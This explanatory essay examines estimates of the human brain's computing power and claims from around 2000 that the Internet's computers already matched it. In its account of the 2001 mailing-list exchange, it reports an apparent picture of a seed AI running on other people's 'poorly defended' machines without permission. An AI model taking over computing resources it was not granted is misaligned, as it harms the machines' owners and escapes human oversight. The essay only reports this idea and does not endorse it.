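# The computing power of the human brain, and whether the networked computers of the 1990s had enough to emulate one

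## What "enough computing power" means, and who said the Internet had it

The computing power of the human brain is the number of basic steps per second a computer would have to perform to do what a brain does. Brains have no clock speed and do not execute instructions, so researchers have to estimate the figure from anatomy, from energy use, or from how well computers do at tasks that people and animals also do. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 10 billion. Nevertheless, around 2000 several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) claimed that the computers on the Internet together already had enough computing power.

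Whether they were right depends on how much arithmetic it takes to do what a brain does, how much computing power the networks of the time had, and how much of it could have gone to a single task. It also depends on what they meant by "enough", which they rarely defined.

### Neurons, operations and powers of ten

The human brain contains a little under a hundred billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike runs along the neuron's output fibre and reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each synapse makes the receiving cell slightly more or less likely to fire. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses, so the whole brain has roughly a hundred trillion. Their strengths vary and change with experience, and most neuroscientists think the brain stores much of what it learns through these changes.

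The general measure of a computer's speed is operations per second, where an operation is a basic step such as an addition. Engineers in the 1990s usually rated processors in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Scientific users preferred FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part.

The two units are only roughly interchangeable. Many instructions do no arithmetic, and instead fetch a number from memory, compare two values, or jump to another part of the program. An old processor without special circuits for fractional numbers might need dozens of instructions for one floating point multiplication, while a processor built for scientific work can do several in one instruction. The same machine can therefore score several times higher on one scale than on the other, or sometimes more. Clock speed, in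 hertz, measures only the ticks that pace a processor, not the work done in each tick. These differences matter a good deal for most engineering purposes, but much less for comparisons with the brain, because the uncertainty about the brain is so much larger.

Numbers this large are easiest to handle as powers of ten. A million is 10^6, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. The prefix tera- means 10^12, peta- means 10^15 and exa- means 10^18. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so estimates of 10^14 and 10^17 differ by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand.

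The number of operations needed to emulate a spike depends on how much detail the model includes. A modeller may treat the spike's arrival at a synapse as a single addition, or may simulate the chemistry inside the synapse, which takes thousands of operations or more. *Global computing capacity*, an AI Impacts page since marked as out of date, gives published estimates for one brain that range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of about 300 billion, with a median of 10^18.

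### Three things "enough" can mean

In the simplest sense, the Internet had enough computing power if its raw capacity exceeded the brain's estimated operations per second. Raw capacity is the sum of the speeds of all the machines, as if none ever had to wait for another. This comparison requires no program or understanding of how a brain works, and the result would be the same if the machines were not connected. An actual calculation depends on usable capacity, the part of the total that can work on a given task after accounting for memory, communication and waiting.

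A writer may instead mean that the hardware would suffice for a functional match, a system that performs tasks as well as a human brain without copying its workings. The brain's computing power is then at best a loose guide to how much such a system would need. A pocket calculator divides eight-digit numbers faster than any person, with a tiny fraction of even the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, because its designers gave it a procedure that suits its circuits. Programmers in the 1990s had no procedure that could follow a conversation in a noisy room nearly as well as a person, however much hardware they used. The computing power needed for a functional match therefore depends on the software, which nobody had written.

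In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also defined superintelligence functionally, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He left open what it runs on, explicitly allowing "an ensemble of networked computers". Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose brain estimate many of these writers knew, also separated hardware from software. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by the online magazine Edge, he expected that in about twenty years a thousand dollars would buy 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second, his figure for the brain. He called the question of whether anyone would have the software more controversial.

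The most demanding reading of "enough computing power" is enough for whole brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation has to follow the brain's own method even where another would take less computation, except in details that turn out not to affect behaviour. It also needs a map of which neurons connect to which and how strongly, enough memory to hold that map, and links fast enough to carry each simulated spike to thousands of other simulated neurons on time. A computer with enough memory but a hundredth of the required speed could still run the emulation at a hundredth of the pace of life, so "enough" here tacitly means enough to keep up with a living brain.

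A network could have enough computing power in one of these senses but not in another. With clever software, matching the brain's function might take far less arithmetic than a brain estimate suggests, so a network could fall short on raw arithmetic and still be sufficient. A network could also exceed the brain's figure many times over and be useless for emulation because its machines could not exchange spikes quickly enough. An emulation that runs at full speed needs enough raw arithmetic, but raw arithmetic alone is never sufficient.

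### What the claimants wrote

At the start of the 1990s, even enthusiasts thought brain-level hardware was still in the future. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence. His 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* described hardware as powerful as a human brain as a future development.

The idea that the Internet might change this timetable was circulating by 1996 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped for radical technological change. Dan Clemmensen argued there that the computing power available to a single researcher was growing much faster than processors were improving, "as machines have joined the internet". He thought that at some critical mass, one seed could tip the whole network into a new state. His words survive in a reply of 14 October by the economist Robin Hanson,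 *Re: What is Intelligence?* (Hanson 1996). Hanson answered that machines had been joining the Internet for a long time with no visible takeoff, and that an unstated critical number looked to him like "wishful thinking". Clemmensen did not compare the Internet with a brain, so his argument was not an early form of the claim that it had enough computing power to emulate one. If anything, he was saying that the Internet of 1996 did not have enough, since he held that the critical mass "has not yet been reached", though he allowed that the missing ingredient might be a piece of software.

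Two years later, on the same list, the young AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said outright that the Internet had enough computing power for an intelligence of more than human ability. In a post of 18 September, part of the debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) about Vinge's singularity, he wrote that he could have one running within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme. With much less computing power than a brain's, he expected to need about ten years, but he believed he could still do it "given a substantial fraction of the current Internet". He added, "We passed the point of no return in 1996."

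This is a strong form of the functional reading, and Yudkowsky was confident about a program he had not yet written. He used the Internet as an example of having *less* than a brain's worth of computing power, so citing the post as evidence that the Internet of 1998 matched a brain in raw arithmetic reverses his meaning. In an earlier essay, which Hanson quoted in the same debate, Yudkowsky had called the world's artificial computing power "so small as to be irrelevant", but there he was comparing it with all human brains together, a standard several billion times higher than one brain.

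*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes how to build a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than a person and improves its own design until it is more capable. Running the final version across the Internet had been a major part of the plan, but Yudkowsky decided to rent supercomputers instead. A primary reason he gave was that the public or governments were likely to oppose using the Internet this way. The AI would not copy a human brain, and he expected building it to take a great deal of original design rather than "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware".

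The 1990s therefore produced an explicit claim that the Internet had enough computing power for a functional match. The surviving texts from this circle that compare the Internet's total with a single brain's, and find the Internet ahead, are later. The earliest is *Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web*, which appeared on Kurzweil's website on 7 March 2001. It said that the computing power and data potentially accessible over the Internet were enormous and growing daily, "by some estimates already greater than that of a human brain". The word "already" extends the claim back into the 1990s, and many of the computers online in early 2001 also dated from that decade.

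It is not certain who wrote the essay. Readers sometimes credit Kurzweil, but the copy in an online archive of his writings has no author's name on it. The archive also holds an article by the journalist Kevin Kelly, so the essay's presence there is weak evidence that Kurzweil wrote it. Much of the essay promotes the Open Mind Initiative, a project to collect common-sense knowledge from volunteers on the Web. David Stork, a pattern recognition researcher, founded that project, so he is more likely than Kurzweil to be the author.

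Whoever wrote the sentence meant raw arithmetic, and thought little followed from it. The author didn't identify the estimates behind the claim, and lumped data together with computing power. Later, the author called raw computing power an "overrated" requirement for intelligent systems, argued that software and training data were the real bottlenecks, and denied that AI on the Web was imminent. The author also wrote that supercomputers of the day had the computational power of a fly's nervous system, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about the Internet. A fly has somewhat over a hundred thousand neurons, and a person has nearly a million times as many. If computing power scales with the number of neurons, both statements could be true only if the Internet equaled several hundred thousand supercomputers.

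The bluntest version of the claim came within weeks. On 25 May 2001, Spike Jones asked on a mailing list whether the world's computers were still too weak for a newly built seed AI to improve itself rapidly. Yudkowsky replied that "There's enough computing power on the Internet right now" and that it was enough "for transhumanity", meaning minds beyond the human level. He added that two acquaintances preferred to call it "poorly defended" computing power, so they were evidently picturing an AI that would use other people's machines without permission. The sentence survives because Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, quoted it two days later to reject it, arguing that slow links would make most of that power unusable. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the Internet or for the brain. Given his 1998 post, he again seems to have meant a functional match.

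The AI researcher Ben Goertzel likewise wrote in *Creating Internet Intelligence* that the Internet "contains all the computational firepower needed" for a distributed system that would surpass human intelligence in many ways. This is also a claim about performance, and it doesn't specify how such a system would work.

Kelly, who had edited Wired magazine in its early years, brought the idea to a much larger audience and attached numbers to it. In Wired's *We Are the Web* (2005) he treated all networked devices as one planet-sized Machine, which had "already surpassed the 20-petahertz threshold for potential intelligence" that Kurzweil had calculated. Twenty petahertz is 2 × 10^16 cycles per second, so Kelly had relabelled Kurzweil's calculations per second as clock cycles. He counted a billion active PCs, which would together reach that total at only 20 megahertz each, a speed typical of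 the late 1980s. In the same article, however, he gave the Machine's speed as about one megahertz, because people sent a million emails a second, and he compared web pages with neurons and hyperlinks with synapses. Only the petahertz figure relates to how much calculating the machines could do.

Kelly made another estimate in *Dimensions of the One Machine* (2007), on his blog The Technium, and got "1 HB (Human Brain) equivalent". He compared about 170 quadrillion transistors with 100 billion neurons, and 55 trillion hyperlinks with at most 100 trillion synapses. He put the surplus of transistors over neurons at five orders of magnitude, though his own figures make it six. The estimate of one brain seems to rest on the hyperlinks, which do nothing until somebody clicks on them. A year later, in *Tap Into the 12-Million-Teraflop Handheld Megacomputer*, Kelly (2008) counted operations per second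 instead. Twelve million teraflops is 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 600 brains by Kurzweil's figure. Much of that increase came from the change of measure, since the network had not grown six-hundredfold in a year. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski compared storage and communication, not arithmetic. In *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain*, he judged the Internet to be within reach of the brain's raw capacity for both.

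None of these writers claimed that the Internet could run an emulation of a particular person's brain. That claim came from later retellings, and it would require more of the network than what Yudkowsky or Kelly described.

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who inventoried the world's information technology, estimated that all the general-purpose computers on Earth in 2007, online or not, could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. Timmer reported for the technology site Ars Technica that they put this "in the same ballpark area" as the maximum number of nerve impulses in just one human brain. The two figures are close only if each impulse counts once for every synapse it reaches. A neuron can fire perhaps a thousand times a second at most, so a hundred billion neurons fire no more than about 10^14 times a second. The computers' total equals 320 brains by Kurzweil's estimate, about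 six by the median that AI Impacts found, and less than a millionth of one brain by the highest estimate on that group's list.

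## Counting synapses and spikes

Counting each impulse once for every synapse it reaches is also the most common way to estimate the brain's computing power. It takes one multiplication:

operations per second = number of synapses × average spikes per second × operations per spike arriving at a synapse

Multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the average firing rate gives the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second. This is a biological quantity that better instruments could measure more precisely. The number of computer operations needed for each arrival depends on how detailed the model is, and nobody has been able to test on a whole brain how much detail is needed.

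*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) works through the method in unusual detail. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts, most of them neuroscientists. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's functions. Because he got his figures by modelling the brain's cells, they also bear on emulation, which would need at least as much detail and perhaps much more.

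### How many synapses there are

Neurons are easier to count than synapses. In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues used a protein that marks neurons to estimate that the adult male brain has 86.1 billion of them, give or take 8.1 billion. Carlsmith uses this count, rounded to 100 billion. Even basic counts in this field have been badly wrong, though. Neuroscientists widely accepted that the brain had ten glia (non-neuronal cells) for every neuron, until better methods lowered the estimate to about one.

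Synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they can be seen only with an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. Most of the figures Carlsmith found fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain. AI Impacts puts the total at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, near the bottom of that range, while the brain modeller Henry Markram uses 10^15.

### How often neurons fire

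Neurons can fire very fast for short periods. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites some that reach 500 spikes a second. But the estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate of all neurons over a long time, which is lower because many neurons are nearly idle for long stretches.

Researchers can measure firing rates with electrodes or infer the average from the brain's energy supply. Electrode measurements give higher rates. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites rates from 0.15 to 16 spikes a second, with means of 1.5 to 4, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10.

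These recordings probably overstate the average firing rate, because experimenters usually find a neuron by its spikes and so tend to miss quiet cells. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* uses a baseline of 25 spikes a second for the main cells of the auditory cortex, but warns that large, fast-firing neurons probably dominate its data. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that around 90% of neurons are "silent" in this sense, and suggests dividing many published rates by about ten.

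The energy argument avoids this bias because it starts from what the whole tissue consumes. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie made the best-known calculation in 2003, and AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) sets out the steps. Lennie used brain scans of how fast the cortex burns glucose to work out that it uses about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules a minute of ATP, the compound that carries energy inside cells. He assigned 13% of this to pumping sodium and potassium back across the cell membrane after spikes. That gives each of the 19 billion cortical neurons about 390 million molecules a second. He estimated that the pumping after one spike takes 2.2 billion molecules, so the average neuron has enough energy to spike only about every six seconds, or 0.16 times a second.

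Lennie also tried inputs that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, and still got only 0.94 spikes a second. Carlsmith reports that, by Lennie's estimate, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body does.

Lennie's result depends heavily on how much energy a spike uses. *Energetic Constraints* gives a figure based on rodents of 1.19 × 10^8 ATP molecules per spike, about an eighteenth of his. With that figure, the same energy would support an average of about three spikes a second. But a human spike should use more energy because human neurons have longer fibres, and the rodent figure leaves out the effects on receiving cells. The energy evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the average is nearer 0.2 or 3. It does count strongly against 100, because even with the rodent figure, that rate would use about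 five times the total energy that *Energetic Constraints* gives for grey matter.

Lennie's calculation covers only the cortex, which has less than a quarter of the brain's neurons. The rest don't seem to fire much more often. The granule cells of the cerebellum, which make up at least half of all neurons, fire spontaneously about 0.5 times a second, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. A rough calculation for the whole brain in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, based on a power supply of about 10 watts, gives about one spike a second per neuron.

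Carlsmith settled on an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, giving most weight to the energy evidence. He allowed that 10 is possible, which would raise the top of his range tenfold.

A small minority of neurons fire most of the spikes, so multiplying the average firing rate by the number of synapses is accurate only if these neurons have about as many outgoing synapses as the rest. If they had twice as many, the true number of spikes arriving at synapses could be nearly double the estimate. This error would be small compared with the other uncertainties, but recordings of the average rate would not reveal it.

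### From 10^13 to 10^17

In the simplest model, each synapse has a number called its weight. When a spike arrives, the computer does one addition, adding the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This addition doesn't need to be very precise. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found for the information in a synapse's strength range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, compared with the 32 bits of a standard floating point number.

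The low inputs give 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 operation per spike, or 10^13 FLOP/s. The high inputs give 10^15 × 1 × 100, or 10^17 FLOP/s.

When a spike reaches a synapse, channels in the receiving cell's membrane open and close over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 operations per spike to follow that time course. Carlsmith chose the allowance of 100 operations to cover Sarpeshkar's figure and leave some room for whatever else the simple model omits.

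The two results differ by a factor of 10,000. The synapse count accounts for a factor of 10, the firing rate for another 10, and the operations per spike arrival for 100. Carlsmith points out that a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron might not have the energy for the higher firing rates. If so, the top of the range combines two inputs that could not both be true.

### What the neuron's response and learning add

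A model also has to compute whether each neuron fires in response to its inputs, which can take as much computation as handling the synapses. There are a thousand to ten thousand synapses for every neuron, but a typical program updates every neuron at least a thousand times a second, while the average synapse receives a spike once a second or less.

Carlsmith compares several models of how a neuron responds to its inputs. The one that takes the least computation comes from artificial neural networks, whose units add up their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. It takes one operation every 10 milliseconds, or 100 a second per neuron. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich devised a pair of equations that reproduce many of the firing patterns of real cells with 13 operations per millisecond, or 13,000 a second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic account of how ions crossing the membrane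 produce a spike, takes 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million a second. For 100 billion neurons, the three models require roughly 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more complex than necessary, partly because simpler models predict the behaviour of real neurons fairly well. In one set of laboratory tests, simplified models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, the branching fibres where most signals arrive. This made the spikes easier to predict than they would be in a living brain.

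The total also depends on how often the program runs the neuron model. Running the Hodgkin–Huxley model for a millisecond takes 1,200 operations, and Sarpeshkar seems to have counted these only when a neuron fires. If each neuron fires once a second, the model would then take about 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, a thousandth of what it would take if the program ran it continuously.

For learning, Carlsmith allows from less than one to 100 operations per arriving spike. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse changes strength according to the firing of the cells on either side of it, which takes perhaps three to five operations per update. Artificial networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each connection in the direction that reduces the error and roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. In some newer models, each synapse has several interacting variables to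 protect old memories, which might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

Slow changes add little computation even if each one is complicated. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Still, neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, and Carlsmith counts this among his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. If so, the synapse count would be the wrong starting point for estimating how much computation learning takes.

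Adding the estimates for synapses, neurons and learning gives 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith ignores the factor of three as false precision. He also acknowledges that he did not analyse the parts independently. He started from one operation per arrival, then asked what an extra factor of 10 or 100 would cover. This method tends to produce similar ranges, so their agreement adds little support.

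### Where Bostrom's and Kurzweil's figures come from

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom used the same multiplication, with 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, an average of 100 signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second, counting each bit as one operation without explaining why. He presented this as an upper bound because the brain appears to be highly redundant, and his lower alternative was Hans Moravec's 10^14. A finer time step would have raised the estimate tenfold, but he left it out because his other inputs already looked too high.

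Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 computations a second goes back at least to a magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil 1992), in which he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 computations a second. He assumed that every connection was computing all the time, and he didn't call the 200 a firing rate. In a 2005 book that Carlsmith quotes, he started instead from a "reset time" of five milliseconds, which gives the same 200 a second. That figure is closer to a connection's maximum rate than to its average rate.

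Carlsmith quotes several other versions. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used 10^15 synapses and 10 impulses a second, and in 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark used the same number of synapses and one firing a second. Robert Freitas, a writer on nanotechnology, got a much lower figure in 1996 by treating each arriving spike as one bit and dividing the total by 64, the number of bits a supercomputer handled at once. Bostrom counted each arriving spike as five operations, Kurzweil counted it as one, and Freitas counted it as 1/64 of one.

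| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes or computations per second | Operations for each | Total per second | Total at one spike a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10^13 | 10 | 1/64 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^11 |
| Carlsmith, low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
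| Carlsmith, high | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 | 10^17 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |

At one spike a second, Kurzweil's total falls by a factor of 200, which puts it within the range of 10^13 to 10^15 that Carlsmith gets with one operation per arrival. Bostrom's falls by a factor of 100 and exceeds that range only because of the five bits. The assumed rate therefore explains most of the gap. The original totals look compatible with Carlsmith's full range because assuming a rate about a hundred times too high raises the total as much as allowing a hundred operations per spike.

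The correction lowers the raw capacity a network needs to qualify. With the same number of synapses and one spike a second, the threshold that Kelly borrowed from Kurzweil would have been 10^14.

Many people have arrived at similar figures, but this is little reassurance because they all multiplied the same quantities. Carlsmith says that if the approach is wrong, none of their estimates is a good guide.

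### Silent synapses and failed transmission

At one spike a second, the average synapse is idle for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate leaves out this idle time, but a computer saves that work only if it can skip idle synapses. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update may take more than one operation.

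Programs can avoid most of these wasted updates. A 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when a spike arrived. Carlsmith therefore treats the waste as an engineering problem. That is reasonable if synapses need no calculation between spikes. If learning depends on chemical processes that continue between spikes, some of those updates become necessary.

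Many spikes also have no effect when they arrive. At some release sites the chance that a spike releases any chemical transmitter is below 10%, and at others it is above 90%. The estimate should not be reduced by the proportion that fail, because a program that imitates the failures has to determine which spikes fail, and so does some work for every arrival. It could instead scale each weight by its chance of success, but it would still perform an addition for every spike.

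Randomness might also increase the amount of computation the model needs. Carlsmith doubts that it would by much, because the failures seem to follow a simple probability distribution that a computer can sample in few operations, and many neural network models leave them out. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways. If it does, Carlsmith's allowance of 100 operations would cover some of the extra computation.

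### Spikes that need more than one operation

Dendrites are a more serious difficulty because they do more than pass signals to the cell body. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can reinforce one another, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed a network seven layers deep. Carlsmith calculates that running it would take about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for the brain, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

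Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor. When the researchers removed its effects from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. They also said that a smaller network might manage the full task, so their result is an upper bound on what the prediction requires. Needing a large network to predict a neuron also doesn't mean that the neuron does as much useful computation as the network. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it.

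Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to expect that modeling dendrites would take little extra computation. If each branch adds up its own inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, the tree shape limits the number of these functions. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no branches needs 1,010 operations, with 1,000 to add the inputs and 10 to turn the sum into an output. Ten branches with 100 inputs each raise the total only to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total grows by a factor of about 11 at most.

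The tree argument works only if the program already processes every input at every step. With 1,000 inputs at one spike a second, on average only one input is active in any millisecond, and the basic estimate counts a single addition. A program that recalculated 100 branches every millisecond would do hundreds of times as much work. So the argument limits how much computation dendrites add to a program that updates everything, but dendrites could still raise the much lower estimate that comes from counting spikes. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation the neuron's response requires. Kurzweil later allowed for them too, with 1,000 calculations per arriving spike and a total of 10^19.

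### Whether signals are the right thing to count

The method also assumes that the brain computes with signals between cells. The argument for this is that a process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that reproduced every cell's signals would reproduce the brain's performance, even if it left out the processes inside the cells.

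But a short signal may take a great deal of computation to produce. Carlsmith cites a number about 800 bits long that took roughly 900 years of processor time to split into its prime factors. So the number of signals entering and leaving a cell doesn't by itself set an upper limit on the computation done in between.

The brain also has signals other than spikes. Neurons release slower chemical messengers that spread to whole groups of cells, glia respond to activity at synapses, and some neurons are joined by electrical synapses that pass current directly. Carlsmith doesn't expect these to add much to the total computation. Releasing one packet of a slow messenger can take several hundred spikes, and glia use far less energy than neurons. The case is weaker for electrical synapses, because a program may have to update them every millisecond. Unless they are about a thousand times rarer than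 ordinary synapses, their updates would dominate the total.

The count could also be much too high. Someone who didn't understand computers might apply this method to a modern graphics chip by counting one operation for each of its 20 billion transistors at each of its billion clock ticks per second. They would get 2 × 10^19 operations per second for a chip that performs about 10^14, which is 200,000 times too high. Neurons and synapses may similarly be the wrong level of detail, and recordings give some support to this. One study that Carlsmith cites found that about ten variables could describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.

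In his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith finds the case for needing less computing power than his range more convincing than the case for needing more. But redundancy saves computing power only if someone knows what a group of neurons does and can replace it with something simpler. Bostrom recognised this in the 1990s. He thought it would eventually be possible to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with modules that needed less computing power, but warned that researchers might first have to build a working brain model neuron by neuron to find out how.

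## Scaling up from the retina and other imitated parts

Engineers have efficient programs that do the job of a few small pieces of the nervous system. The computing power such a program needs is a rough measure of how much computing the tissue does. Multiplying it by how many times larger the brain is than the tissue gives an estimate for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It doesn't require deciding how many operations to count for each spike, but it assumes that the program does everything the tissue does and that the rest of the brain is like that tissue.

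### Moravec's retina calculation

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on computer vision since the early 1970s. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did similar work.

The human retina has about 100 million neurons, most of them light receptors. Their signals pass through intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one patch of the image. In Moravec's simplified account, it signals differences in brightness across the patch (an edge) or from one moment to the next (motion).

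Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the cost of one detection at about 100 computer instructions, going by robot vision programs. He estimated that the retina repeats each detection about ten times a second:

1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain would therefore take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) equated this with about a million personal computers of the day.

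These inputs are round numbers. Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images, but they can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 would raise the estimate fivefold. The figure of 100 instructions per detection seems more reliable. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate, although Moravec later wrote of "a few hundred" instructions.

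### Neurons, volume or weight

Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the mid-1980s he scaled up his figure for the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled the same figure by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose to 10^14.

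Even the neuron count is ambiguous, because it depends on whether the retina's light receptors are included. With them, the retina has 100 million neurons to the brain's 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, and the estimate is only 10^12. Without them, the ratio is about 10,000, which gives 10^13.

Scaling by volume also implies that the average brain neuron does much more computing than a retinal one. The retina's 10^9 instructions a second come to 10 for each of its neurons, while the brain's 10^14 come to 1,000. Carlsmith describes an exchange in which Moravec defended this to the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. Moravec argued that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and that the brain can shrink its neurons while using the same total energy and materials. On this view, a given amount of tissue does about the same amount of computing however many cells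 it contains. Sandberg objected that tissues differ too much in structure for their volumes to be comparable, and he preferred to count neurons.

Bostrom overlooked this choice. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes the method as multiplying the capacity of an average neuron in the imitated tissue by the number of neurons in the brain. With Moravec's inputs, that gives 10^12, a hundredth of the 10^14 that Bostrom attributed to him.

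Estimates that scale by weight depend on how much a retina weighs, and sources disagree about that. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, allowed 50,000 MIPS per gram of tissue, or 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram brain. This fits the 0.02 grams he gave elsewhere for the retina's weight. Sarpeshkar, the engineer who budgeted 40 operations per spike, put the retina at 0.4 grams. That would make the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina and lower the estimate to 4 × 10^12 instructions per second.

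Scaling by synapse count raises the estimate again. Sarpeshkar lists about a billion synapses in the retina, so the brain has 100,000 to a million times as many, which gives an estimate of 10^14 to 10^15. Carlsmith gets from 10^12 to 10^15 out of Moravec's single figure for the retina, depending on the basis for scaling. Moravec called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

### The check against chess

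In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that its specialised chips did work that would have taken a general-purpose computer 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, but "hardly anyone else", could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he took the close match as support for his retina estimate.

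Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the brain estimate he was trying to check. A brain estimate of 10^13 would have given an efficiency of 30%, and 10^15 would have given 0.3%. Either could seem plausible for a game that brains did not evolve to play.

Moravec's own figures show how widely the brain's efficiency can vary between tasks. He put people's general-purpose calculating ability at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one part in 10^14 of the computing power he attributed to the brain. Because efficiency can vary this much, a figure that sounds reasonable for chess is little evidence for any particular total of the brain's computing power.

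Deep Blue also relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, which Kasparov could not do. Its 3 million MIPS was the computing power it used to play chess that way. A program that played as well with less searching would have needed fewer MIPS, even though Kasparov's brain would have been the same.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes, is a larger piece of tissue to scale from. Artificial neural networks can sort colour photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people. One of them, EfficientNet-B2, takes about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second.

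Moravec puts the visual cortex at ten billion neurons, about a tenth of the brain's total. Scaling up from the classifier by neurons would give only 10^11 FLOP/s for the whole brain, assuming the classifier does everything the visual cortex does. People also use the visual cortex to judge distance, follow movement and guide their hands, and they recognise objects in conditions where a classifier fails. The estimate must therefore also account for how much of the visual cortex's work is classification and how much more computing a classifier would need to be as reliable as a person.

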